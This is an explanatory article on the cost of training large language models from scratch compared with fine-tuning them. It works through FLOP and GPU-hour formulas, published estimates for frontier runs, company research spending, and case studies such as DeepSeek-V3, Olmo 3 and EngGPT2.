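# The cost of training large AI models from scratch and of adapting them, and who can build and test agents as a result

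## How is the cost of training a model measured?

A large language model is a neural network that reads and writes text as tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training means adjusting them. Training from scratch starts with random weights. Adaptation is any further training of an existing model, called the base model.

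Training a model from scratch can cost tens of thousands of times as much as adapting an existing one, or nearly the same, depending on how much further training the developer does. This difference largely determines who, apart from a few large companies, can build a capable system, and who can rerun someone else's published safety experiment.

### The stages of a model's life

Pretraining comes first and usually takes longest. The model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. Continued pretraining applies the same method to a base model, using a large new body of text or code. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, something scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers call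 what they do to a model after pretraining "post-training", which is chiefly supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. When the model is later used, its weights stay fixed and it only produces text.

A model on its own answers a prompt and stops. An agent is a model run in a loop, where software passes the model's output to tools such as a web browser or a command line and feeds the results back, sometimes for hundreds of steps. One complete attempt at a task is called a rollout, and the record of it is a trajectory. The loop needs no new weights, so in principle anyone can build one around an existing model. But agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do, which raises computing costs.

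### Counting the arithmetic

The basic unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with decimals. FLOP/s is a measure of speed, the number of operations per second. Nearly all the work in a transformer, the standard design for language models, is multiplying matrices of weights by lists of numbers that represent tokens, so the total number of operations is easy to estimate.

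How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives the estimate from a single matrix. When a token passes forward through the network, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass costs 2 FLOP per parameter. Training must then work out how each weight should change. This backward pass needs two more matrix multiplications of the same size. One of them yields the correction for the layer's own weights, and the other yields a correction for the layer's inputs, which the earlier layers need in order to compute theirs. That adds 4 FLOP per parameter, and the sum is a rule of thumb:

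**training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

EleutherAI's *transformer math* gives the same split and credits the rule to papers by OpenAI and DeepMind on how performance grows with scale. Running a trained model requires no backward pass, so each token takes only 2 FLOP per parameter. Reinforcement learning requires computation for both running and training the model, since the model has to write each attempt before it can train on it.

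By the rule, training a hypothetical model with 30 billion parameters from scratch on 6 trillion tokens takes 6 × 30 billion × 6 trillion, or about 1.08 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The rule leaves out attention, the operation in which the model compares each token with the others in the same text. The computation required for attention grows with the square of the text's length. How To Scale Your Model estimates its ratio to all other computation as roughly the text length in tokens divided by eight times the model's width, which is how many numbers represent one token. For a model about 8,000 wide, attention adds some 6% at 4,000 tokens and doubles the total at around 64,000. Narrower models reach that point with shorter texts. The omission hardly matters for ordinary pretraining on short texts, but an agent's trajectories can be long enough to make it significant.

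A mixture-of-experts model needs a different correction. Each layer has many parallel blocks of weights, called experts, instead of one large block, and a small routing component sends each token to only a few of them, typically two. Adding experts increases the parameter count but leaves the work per token about the same. The formula should therefore count only the active parameters, those that a single token passes through. If the invented model had 30 billion parameters in total but only 3 billion active, training it on the same 6 trillion tokens would take a tenth of the arithmetic. The cost usually falls by somewhat less, because the chips must hold all the experts in memory and exchange tokens at every such layer.

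### From arithmetic to dollars

Developers train models on GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel. One chip in use for one hour is a GPU-hour. Each chip has a peak speed, which no real job sustains: chips wait for data from memory, for messages from other chips, and for slower steps to finish. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a job achieves. The conversion into money, in the form that Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use for the research organisation Epoch AI, is:

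**dollars = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour**

The term in brackets is the number of operations one chip performs in an hour, where 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Most such estimates use Nvidia's H100 as the reference chip. Its peak is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so at 40% utilisation it performs about 1.42 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. The hypothetical model therefore needs about 758,000 GPU-hours, which cost about $1.5 million at $2 an hour.

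If a second group downloads the finished model and fine-tunes all its weights on 100 million tokens, the same two formulas give 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 13 GPU-hours, and a cost of $25.

The first run costs 60,000 times as much as the second because it uses 6 trillion tokens rather than 100 million; everything else in the two calculations is the same. The gap in cost between training and adapting a model therefore depends on how many tokens each uses. Continued pretraining of the same model on 600 billion tokens would cost about $152,000, a tenth of the original run, and on 6 trillion tokens it would cost as much as starting again. This comparison assumes that both runs have equal utilisation and train every weight. LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, changes the calculation somewhat.

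Utilisation is the least certain number in the calculation, because outsiders mostly have to guess it. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning on the H800, a variant of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower memory and links. They assume less for reinforcement learning, which spends much of its time generating text (5–20% in their main text, 1–10% in their appendix). Their price range is $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. For the invented model, their highest pretraining utilisation and lowest price give $1.3 million, while their lowest utilisation and highest price give $6.1 million, which is a reason to doubt any estimate of somebody else's training cost that comes without a range.

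The formulas estimate GPU-hours well when a developer publishes measured speeds. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of about 2 billion parameters that a group at Tsinghua University trained from scratch on 1.4 trillion tokens, using Nvidia's consumer RTX 5090 cards. The paper reports the median speed per card in each of two phases. With those speeds, the formulas give about 22,800 GPU-hours, close to the 22,514 the group logged. This is an easier test than it looks, because the speeds were themselves calculated from a count of theoretical FLOP. The match confirms that the factor of 6 is a good approximation of the detailed count.

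Utilisation figures also depend on which peak speed they are measured against, because a chip's peak varies with the precision of the numbers it handles. The RTX 5090 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Luo and colleagues did 72% of their work in 8 bits and report about 73% utilisation for the first phase, measured against a peak weighted for that mix. Dividing the same speed by the 16-bit peak would give more than 100%.

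### GPU-hours and days

A hundred chips running for 10 hours use 1,000 GPU-hours, as do ten chips running for 100 hours. The hypothetical pretraining run would take 32 days on 1,000 chips and nearly 11 years on a single server with eight chips, at the same nominal cost of $1.5 million. The fine-tuning job would take about an hour and a half on that server.

Doubling the number of GPUs does not quite halve the training time. The Tsinghua group ran its first phase on 24 GPUs for 10.4 days and its second on 96 GPUs for 7.2 days. On the larger cluster, the speed of each GPU fell by about a fifth, from 238 to 192 trillion FLOP/s, largely because the GPUs spent more of each step sharing results. The second phase therefore used more GPU-hours per token.

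A developer with enough money may also be unable to rent a thousand linked chips in the same month. The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply* reported that in the spring of 2026, rental capacity without a long contract had sold out across all chip types.

### What an hour costs

Published hourly prices for chips vary widely. Luo and colleagues use $0.31 for an hour on an RTX 5090. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses $14.21 for an hour on a B200, an Nvidia data-centre chip newer than the H100. The worked example uses $2, a common round figure for an hour on an H100.

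Hourly prices alone are not enough to compare the chips, because slower chips do less arithmetic per hour. The table gives the cost of the invented pretraining run on several chips. The speeds and prices come from Luo and colleagues, except for the $2 H100, and utilisation is 40% throughout.

| Chip | Peak speed, 16-bit (trillion FLOP/s) | Price per hour | GPU-hours | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
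| A100 | 312 | $1.79 | 2.40 million | $4.3 million |
| H100 | 989 | $2.00 | 0.76 million | $1.5 million |
| H100 | 989 | $3.25 | 0.76 million | $2.5 million |
| H200 | 989.5 | $4.00 | 0.76 million | $3.0 million |
| RTX 5090 | 209.5 | $0.31 | 3.58 million | $1.1 million |

The A100 costs less per hour than the H100 at either price, but more for the whole run. The RTX 5090 costs less than a sixth as much per hour as the $2 H100, but the run on it is only about a quarter cheaper. Even that overstates the saving, because the card has 32 gigabytes of memory and the weights of a 30-billion-parameter model take up 60 in 16-bit form. Every copy of the model would have to be split across several cards with slow connections between them, which would make 40% utilization hard to sustain. The Tsinghua group chose a 2-billion-parameter model partly for this reason.

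At $14.21 an hour, a B200 would have to do about seven times as much work as a $2 H100 to be equally good value. Renters do not seem to value it nearly that highly. In September 2026, an index from Ornn, a trading platform for computing time, put the H100 at $3.28 and the B200 at $6.75, according to the Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). The $14.21 comes from Amazon's price list for reserved blocks of chips and is more than double the index price for the same hardware. Much of the spread in published costs comes from differences in where the author looked up the price.

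The formulas can underestimate the cost of training small models. Lin and colleagues put the training of a 486-million-parameter model on 8 billion tokens at about 45 B200 GPU-hours, or roughly $640 at their price. The formulas, assuming an H100 at 40% utilization and $2 an hour, predict 16 GPU-hours and $33. Much of the gap comes from the difference in hourly price. The rest comes from the difference in GPU-hours, most likely because a model this small cannot keep a B200 busy.

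H100 rental prices have also been rising. One-year contracts went from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to The Technology Express. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributed the rise to a rush to secure chips as demand for AI services jumped. By mid-October 2026, an index of transactions stood at $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At those two prices, the invented run costs $2.1 million and $2.7 million. So $2 an hour is convenient for arithmetic but somewhat low for late 2026.

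### Owning and renting

The rental price of a chip usually also covers power, buildings and the provider's profit. A developer that owns its chips has no rental price, so its spending can be stated either as the purchase price of the whole cluster or as the amortised cost, which is the part of the hardware's value that a given run uses up.

In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated both the cost of buying the hardware and the amortised cost of the final training run for the largest models released up to the end of 2023. For the amortised cost, they assumed that a chip loses about 28% of its value in a year, as better ones appear, and charged each run for its share of that loss plus electricity. They estimated that the hardware for OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy and that the final training run used up $40 million. Either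 figure is a fair answer to what GPT-4 cost, although the first is twenty times the second. A newcomer without chips must raise something closer to the first, unless it can rent them. Estimates based on public rental prices were, on average, about twice as high as the amortised ones.

The same pattern holds for the invented model. If each chip, with its share of the server and network, costs $30,000, a thousand cost $30 million. By the method of Cottier and colleagues, each loses about $1.10 of value per hour at the start of its life, so the pretraining run uses up about $840,000 of the hardware's value, before electricity. Renting the chips for the run would cost $1.5 million.

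The $0.31 for the RTX 5090 is an owner's figure of this kind. Nvidia's licence terms leave hardly any public rental market for the card, so Luo and colleagues spread their own hardware and electricity costs over five years and divided the monthly cost by the total hours in the month. That is reasonable for a cluster that is always busy. A laboratory whose cards are idle half the time pays nearly twice as much per useful hour, and one that owns no cards cannot get this price.

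### What a quoted cost leaves out

Most published figures cover only the final training run, the one that produces the released model. Luo and colleagues are unusually open about what their figure covers. Their headline cost of $6,900 is the price of rerunning the finished pretraining recipe once. It excludes acquiring and preparing the data, the small trial models used to choose the data, failed and exploratory runs, post-training, evaluation, storage, networking, and salaries. They call it a cost of reproduction, and it is a good estimate of what a second group would pay to repeat the run with the recipe in hand, but not of what the first group spent.

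Large developers spend more on other costs than on the final training run, which is the cost that gets quoted. At all three companies that Denain and Wu examined, final runs took less than half of the spending on computation for research and development. For the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied in detail, pay for researchers and engineers, including shares, made up 29–49% of the amortised cost of development, and energy made up 2–6%.

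The omitted costs are proportionally largest for the cheapest jobs. The $25 fine-tuning run depends on a base model that cost somebody else $1.5 million or more. It also needs 100 million tokens of good examples, which people must write or a stronger model must generate (called distillation), and both options cost money. Staff time is a further cost. Cottier and colleagues put the median yearly cost of a researcher or engineer at a leading company at $330,000, or about $160 per working hour. At that rate, the computing bill for the fine-tuning run equals less than ten minutes of one person's time.

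## What does a frontier model cost to train from scratch?

The longest public record of what the largest models cost to train is a series of estimates that Epoch AI began in 2024. From a database of 796 notable models, Cottier and colleagues kept the 276 that appeared between October 2015 and the end of 2023 and had an estimate of training computation. They then selected the models that were among the ten largest by training computation when released, and called these frontier models. For each one, they estimated the chip-hours of the final training run and, from those, its amortised cost, including electricity.

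Under this method, a run on year-old chips costs about 28% less per chip-hour than the same run on new ones, because chips lose value as they age. The network that links the servers adds 23% to the price of the hardware. Google does not sell its own chips, called TPUs, so the hardware cost of its models is based on a guess at what the chips cost to make.

*How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) summarises the first version of the study, which covered 45 models and found that the cost of training a frontier model had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. The revised paper's main result uses 41 models and gives the same growth rate, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. The rate is 2.5 using rental prices instead of depreciation, and about 3 (interval 2.4 to 3.7) without the models trained on Google's chips. Individual models lie far from the trend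 line, which accounts for only 58% of the variation in the logarithm of cost. The two most expensive runs at the time were OpenAI's GPT-4, at $40 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra, at $30 million. Cottier and colleagues extended the line from GPT-4 and expected a billion-dollar run by the start of 2027.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a higher growth rate for cost, 3.5-fold a year. The same page has training computation growing fivefold a year since 2020 and chips delivering 49% more performance per dollar each year since 2023. Five divided by 1.49 is about 3.4, close to the 3.5-fold figure. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) came between these two estimates, and the rate in its title equals 2.8-fold growth a year.

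The evidence that cost growth has sped up since 2024 is thin. The new rate lies inside the old interval for models trained without Google's chips, so the choice of models may explain as much of the difference as any real change. But the choice of rate matters for forecasts, because over two years costs rise about sixfold at the old rate and twelvefold at the new one.

### The most expensive run on record

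Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, had the largest training run with a public estimate. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 460 times as much as the hypothetical 30-billion-parameter model in the previous section. The news item *Grok 4 was one of the most expensive AI models to train* gives Epoch's cost estimate as around $490 million, more than nine times Epoch's estimate for Meta's Llama 3.

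The formulas from the previous section give a similar answer. On H100s at 40% utilisation, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 350 million GPU-hours. Renting the chips at $2 an hour would cost $700 million. Counting only their depreciation, at about $1.10 an hour, gives $390 million before electricity. Epoch's figure falls between these two estimates.

That was the record in the summer of 2025, and the public record has hardly moved since. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the cost of the most expensive run in Epoch's database month by month, in 2023 dollars. In July 2026 that cost was still in the hundreds of millions. It was roughly ten times higher than at GPT-4's release 40 months earlier, which is only a doubling each year. If the record had kept growing from Grok 4 at either of Epoch's rates, it would have reached $1.2 billion or $1.7 billion by July 2026.

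The gap has at least two possible explanations. One is that developers have stopped making their biggest runs much bigger. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, written when GPT-5 was current, noted that xAI had trained Grok 4 on more data than any other model, but that it was still not markedly better than smaller rivals. Companies that saw this had reason to spend on better methods first. The other is that companies keep the size of their runs secret. Epoch can estimate a run only when someone outside the company can work out its size, and the database covers only a subset of models.

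Secrecy seems the more likely explanation for 2026, because the hardware has grown so much. Epoch estimates that the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. At 40% utilisation, it could repeat all of Grok 4's training in about ten days. Several companies could therefore easily carry out a billion-dollar run, and one may already have done so. The public data support a minimum of about half a billion dollars for the cost of the most expensive final run, but no good estimate of the maximum.

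### Why the final run is the smaller part

Before a company commits a large cluster to one run for months, it trains and compares many smaller models to choose the network design, the data mixture and dozens of settings. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said in an interview that Transformer quotes that a developer wants to be sure it has "algorithmically got the right thing" before starting the large run. Companies also pay for computation to generate training data, do basic research and train models they never release.

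Denain and Wu estimated what share of research spending goes to final training runs at OpenAI and at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both Chinese companies listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish their accounts. The last two columns of the table follow from the first two by multiplication.

| Company and period | Spending on research computing | Share for final runs | Final runs | Everything else |
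|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $109 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $189 million |

The Chinese companies' share prospectuses list total spending on research computing but not the cost of the final training runs. Denain and Wu estimated that cost by taking the training computation of each released model from Epoch's database and converting it into dollars. A company pays for a model's training some months before the release, so they matched each year of spending with the models released in the year starting one quarter later. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times, each time drawing different values for utilisation, price per GPU-hour and, where the developer had disclosed too little, the amount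 of computation.

The resulting estimates span wide ranges. Much of MiniMax's estimated training cost, for example, comes from one video generator, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops from 22.6% to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. As they note, Denain and Wu could remove the video models' training from the final runs but not the video research from the total, so the true share for the remaining models should be somewhat higher.

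Z.ai's share, by contrast, is probably too large, because its accounts list what it paid to outside providers of computing but leave out the cost of research on its own machines, which makes the total too small. The share also depends heavily on the period chosen. In Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending, Z.ai spent $183 million on research computing in the first half of 2025, which leaves only $33 million for the previous half-year. With spending rising that steeply, moving the window by one quarter changes the share a lot. The same breakdown gives MiniMax $142 million for the first three quarters of 2025, while Denain and Wu give $141 million for those three quarters plus the one before, so the two figures must include different costs. The article's two conflicting utilisation ranges for reinforcement learning add to the uncertainty.

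None of this undermines the main finding, because the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of five for final runs to make up half of OpenAI's research computing in 2024.

The percentages are shares of money. Final runs would make up a larger share of FLOP, because experiments waste more chip time through failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. Suppose a company spends 10% of its research budget on final runs at 30% utilisation, and the other 90% on experiments at 15%. The final runs then account for about 18% of the FLOP. This difference affects any estimate of a company's total computation based on its budget.

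An older estimate put the final run's share of the total much higher. Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times the computation of its final run, which makes the final run 25% to 83% of the total. They based the range mostly on GPT-3 and two attempts to build open models of similar size. They also counted only the work towards one model, whereas Denain and Wu divide by everything a company spends on research computing, including failed projects. Denain and Wu's method is more useful for estimating what it takes to be a frontier developer, since a company cannot know in advance which projects will fail.

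### What the leading companies spend now

OpenAI's $5 billion for 2024 is small by current standards. The best recent evidence comes from Anthropic, which filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026 and added its third-quarter results in November. According to the investment research firm Sacra, Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expense was $9.86 billion in that quarter and $18.8 billion in the first nine months of the year, up from $4.4 billion in the same months of 2025. At the third-quarter rate, less than five days of this expense would cover a training run like Grok 4's.

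Anthropic's computing bill was $5.6 billion in the second quarter (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). The jump in the third quarter overstates how much extra computation the company got, because $5 billion of that quarter's bill went on short-term contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The company says these cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. Still, Anthropic's spending on computing has grown fourfold a year from $433 million in 2023, and OpenAI's has grown threefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

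These totals include the cost of serving customers as well as research. The latest available split is for 2025, when Epoch estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training and research and $2.7 billion on serving its models. Research's 60% share that year is not a reliable guide to the third quarter of 2026, because the business has changed too much. In 2025, serving cost about 60 cents per dollar of revenue. At that rate, serving alone would have cost $10.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, when revenue was $17 billion. That is more than the whole computing bill. Serving has therefore become cheaper relative to revenue, but by an unknown amount, so research's share could have risen or fallen.

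OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026, and the figures here come from press reports on its accounts. It spent $34 billion in 2025, including about $19 billion on research and development, according to audited figures reported in 财联社's *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026). Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, gives the same total and credits the Financial Times. The $19 billion includes researchers' pay, so OpenAI spent at most that much on research computing, and probably much less.

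A newcomer would therefore need billions or tens of billions of dollars a year to match these companies, even though no published estimate for a single final training run exceeds $500 million.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.576 million

The most famous case of confusing the cost of a final training run with a research budget involved DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that releases its models' weights. In December 2024 it published DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. The technical report gave a training cost of $5.576 million. A month later, when DeepSeek's chatbot succeeded worldwide, many commentators compared this number with the yearly budgets of American companies and concluded that DeepSeek had built a frontier model for almost nothing.

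The number is accurate for what it covers. DeepSeek logged 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800 chips and multiplied them by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million of those hours, extending the model to longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. DeepSeek stated plainly that the sum excludes earlier research and trial runs on the design, the algorithms and the data. The sum also excludes salaries, and it uses an assumed rent instead of the purchase price of the hardware. The cluster had 2,048 chips, which would cost about $60 million to buy at $30,000 each, including each chip's share of the servers and network.

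Outsiders can check the pretraining hours. By the factor-of-6 rule, 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens require 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Spread over the logged hours, that is about 35% of the H800's peak speed for 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek did much of the work in 8 bits, where the peak is higher, so its true utilisation was below 35%. The claimed hours are still plausible.

The fair comparison for DeepSeek-V3 is with other final runs at rental prices. GPT-4's $40 million is an amortised figure, and rental-based estimates run about twice as high, so GPT-4 would come to about $80 million. DeepSeek-V3 cost about a fourteenth of that, nearly two years later, which is a large saving even after correcting the popular story. If final runs made up the same share of research computing at DeepSeek as at the three companies in the table, the computing budget for the research behind V3 would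 have been $25 million to $58 million. That is a rough guess, since DeepSeek has published no accounts.

### An estimate for DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek released the successor in April 2026. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters with 49 billion active, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and DeepSeek trained it on about 33 trillion tokens. Hugging Face's account of the release describes the design and the test results in detail but reports no training cost, so what follows is an estimate:

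**6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP**

This is three times the computation used for V3. If DeepSeek got as much computation from each chip-hour as it did with V3, pretraining took about 7.9 million H800-hours, which would cost about $16 million at $2 an hour. Under the ranges that Denain and Wu use for utilisation and price, the cost could be from $12 million to $55 million.

The estimate covers only pretraining and leaves out the computation for attention. That omission probably matters less than usual, because V4 compresses what it stores about earlier tokens. With a million tokens of context, it needs 27% of the arithmetic per token that its predecessor V3.2 did. Leaving out reinforcement learning is likely to matter more. DeepSeek trained V4 to act as an agent in real software environments and built a system that runs hundreds of thousands of these environments at once. Post-training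 took 0.2% of the GPU-hours for V3, and there is no reason to expect such a small share for V4.

By this estimate, V4-Pro's pretraining took about a fiftieth of the computation used to train Grok 4. Yet V4-Pro came close to the best closed models at the time on some tests of agents. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real software bugs, it solved 80.6% of the problems and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 80.8%. It was further behind on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, where it scored 67.9 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 75.1. The leading companies have since released stronger models.

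### Do followers save by copying?

One explanation for such cheap models is that it costs less to follow than to lead. A leader has to try many ideas to find the few that work at scale. A follower can read the leader's papers, hear rumours, study how the finished model behaves, or train on its outputs. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps. A follower that can skip most of the experiments pays for little more than the final run, which costs less than the experiments. On OpenAI's 2024 figures, a follower that skipped all of them would have needed about a tenth of the leader's research computing.

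Denain and Wu tested a prediction that follows from this argument, that companies behind the frontier should spend a larger share of their research computing on final runs than the leader does. MiniMax fits the prediction, at 22.6% against OpenAI's 9.6%, but Z.ai's 12.3% is hardly different from OpenAI's share. MiniMax's higher share also depends on the video generator, whose cost is very uncertain. Without it, MiniMax's share is close to Z.ai's. Denain and Wu judged the evidence inconclusive, which seems right for three companies with error bars this wide.

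The test can also fail because a follower that saves on experiments may not spend the money on final runs. It might instead run different experiments, aimed at cheaper designs or at products the leader does not sell. Its ratio would then look like the leader's even though it had copied a great deal. V4's new attention design is the kind that takes original research, and DeepSeek's low costs come partly from such work and partly from whatever it learned from others. Chips and training methods also improve for everyone, so a model trained later costs less even if its developer copies nothing.

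The evidence is more direct for one channel, distillation from a rival's model. Denain and Wu report that Anthropic has accused MiniMax of drawing more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models in a large-scale distillation campaign. That is more than Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek or Moonshot, another Chinese developer. Denain and Wu consider this consistent with MiniMax's high share. However, the count comes from a competitor with an interest in the matter. Denain and Wu also do not say when the exchanges took place, and any after September 2025 could not have reduced the spending in their data.

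If each of the 13 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens (an assumption), the total would be 26 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of V4's pretraining data but 260 times the amount in the $25 fine-tuning job of the previous section. Training that job's 30-billion-parameter model on all of them would cost about $6,600. The expensive part of such a dataset is the model that wrote the answers, which the leader has already paid for. Distillation of this kind can therefore save a follower much of the cost of post-training data and of learning what good answers look like, but it does not replace pretraining, which MiniMax still had to pay for.

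The evidence is much weaker for Z.ai. The testing company Andon Labs found that Z.ai's model GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude. That could come from training on Claude's outputs, or from the many Claude conversations people have posted on the web. Denain and Wu give the finding little weight.

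## What can a group with less than five million dollars train from scratch?

At $2 per GPU-hour and 40% utilisation, $5 million pays for 2.5 million hours on H100s, or about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is roughly what DeepSeek used to pretrain V3, and less than 1% of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Three groups outside the leading companies have published detailed accounts of training runs that cost about $2.75 million, €500,000 and $6,900.

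Some of these groups released fully open models, which come with the training code, the training data, the order in which the data were used, and intermediate versions of the model. Another group can use these to repeat the training run, or restart it partway through with one thing changed. Anyone can also download an open-weight model, run it and train it further, but the developer usually withholds the data, their order and the intermediate versions.

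*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why access to training data matters. In some studies, reinforcement learning improved a model as much with meaningless rewards as with correct ones. One explanation is that the model had already seen the test questions during training, which outsiders can't check if the data are secret.

### A 32-billion-parameter model for $2.75 million

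The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, released the fully open Olmo 3 models at the end of 2025. The larger one has 32 billion parameters, and its main pretraining stage covered 5.5 trillion tokens. That stage takes 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the factor-of-6 rule, almost the same as training the hypothetical model in the first section, so Olmo 3 is a good test of that section's formulas.

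The formulas predict that this stage would take about 740,000 GPU-hours and cost $1.5 million. It took about 977,000 GPU-hours, which would cost nearly $2 million. The chips ran at about 41% utilisation when everything worked, and at that speed the stage would have taken 780,000 GPU-hours. Crashes, restarts and other engineering problems account for the remaining 200,000.

The $2.75 million covers the whole period from the start of training to the evaluation of the first finished reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think 32B, not just this stage. It is the price of 1,024 H100s for 56 days at $2 per GPU-hour.

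| Stage | Elapsed time | GPUs | Work done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 44.5 days | 512 for 9.5 days, then 1,024 | 5.5 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | 1.5 days | two runs on 512 each | 100 billion tokens per run, rich in maths and code; the two results averaged |
| Long-context extension | 1 day | 1,024 | 100 billion tokens, to raise the maximum text length from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2 days | four runs on 256 each | four learning rates compared |
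| Preference tuning | about 2 days | 64 per run | training on pairs of better and worse answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 5 days | not stated | at least one day lost to instability |

Ettinger and colleagues report how many days the work took because they think a single dollar figure, such as DeepSeek's $5.576 million, poorly reflects the resources a model needs. Post-training and the evaluations between stages took much of that time, and a count of pretraining hours leaves out both. Post-training also has less theory to guide it, so the team had to run each stage several times with different settings. The project also needed a thousand linked chips for two months. A group with 64 chips would need about two and a half years to get the same number of GPU-hours.

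Pricing the whole cluster slightly overstates the cost of this model, because it includes about $230,000 for 512 chips that pretraining did not use in the first 9.5 days. But it leaves out the work of finding the recipe, which the team did on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. At the published training speed, pretraining the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 would cost about $430,000. The team chose the maths data by running 80 short trials, typically on 10 billion tokens each, which would cost about $58,000 altogether even if they all used 7-billion-parameter models. The whole-cluster figure also excludes $226,000 for a further 21 days of reinforcement learning on 224 GPUs, which produced the improved Olmo 3.1 Think.

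Staff probably cost more than the chips. The paper lists 30 core contributors. A year of their time would cost about $5 million at half the median pay that Cottier and colleagues found at leading companies.

The improved model, Olmo 3.1 Think, is roughly as good as Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model of the same size that the Chinese company Alibaba trained on about six times as many tokens. Olmo 3.1 Think scored higher on AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems (78.1 to 70.9). Qwen 3 scored higher on LiveCodeBench, a programming test (90.2 to 83.3), and on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA (67.3 to 57.5).

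### A mixture-of-experts model on older chips

*EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-weight model from the Italian IT company Engineering Group. The model has 16 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token. The company trained it on 2.5 trillion tokens, about a quarter of them Italian, using up to 512 A100s, the H100's predecessor.

Pretraining took about 235,000 GPU-hours over 23 days. Extending the text length took another 2,000, midtraining 12,000 and post-training 4,000. The stated cost of €500,000 is the total, rounded to 250,000 GPU-hours, multiplied by an assumed price of €2 per GPU-hour.

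Utilisation was low throughout, averaging 21% in pretraining, 14% in the long-context stage and 8% in midtraining, and staying well below 10% in post-training. The team kept the exchange of tokens between experts mostly inside single four-chip servers, but utilisation still fell from 22.6% on 256 chips to 20.2% on 512. Small batches, frequent evaluations and generating text one token at a time made post-training slower still.

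Training on old chips at low utilisation is expensive. Ciarfaglia and colleagues put the total computation at 5.7 × 10²² FLOP, which H100s at 40% utilisation would do in 40,000 GPU-hours, for $80,000. A mixture-of-experts model might not reach 40%, but much of the €500,000 cost was due to the machines available and how well the software used them.

The team could afford only one full attempt, so they did a trial run first. After the first 600 billion tokens of pretraining, they took the resulting model through all the later stages before committing the rest of the budget.

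The later stages were cheap and had large effects. During midtraining, the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from about 55 to 68, although part of the gain may come from letting the model reason before answering. Post-training used about €8,000 of computing and raised the AIME 2026 score from 47 to 70. A problem on AIME counted as solved if any of eight attempts was right, so these scores are not comparable with Olmo's.

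On the harder MMLU-Pro test of general knowledge, EngGPT2 scored 57.3, ahead of Meta's older Llama 3.1 8B at 49.3 but far behind Alibaba's Qwen3-14B at 77.3. It is weak at calling tools, the basic skill of an agent, and scored 48.5 on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, compared with 74.3 for Qwen3-14B.

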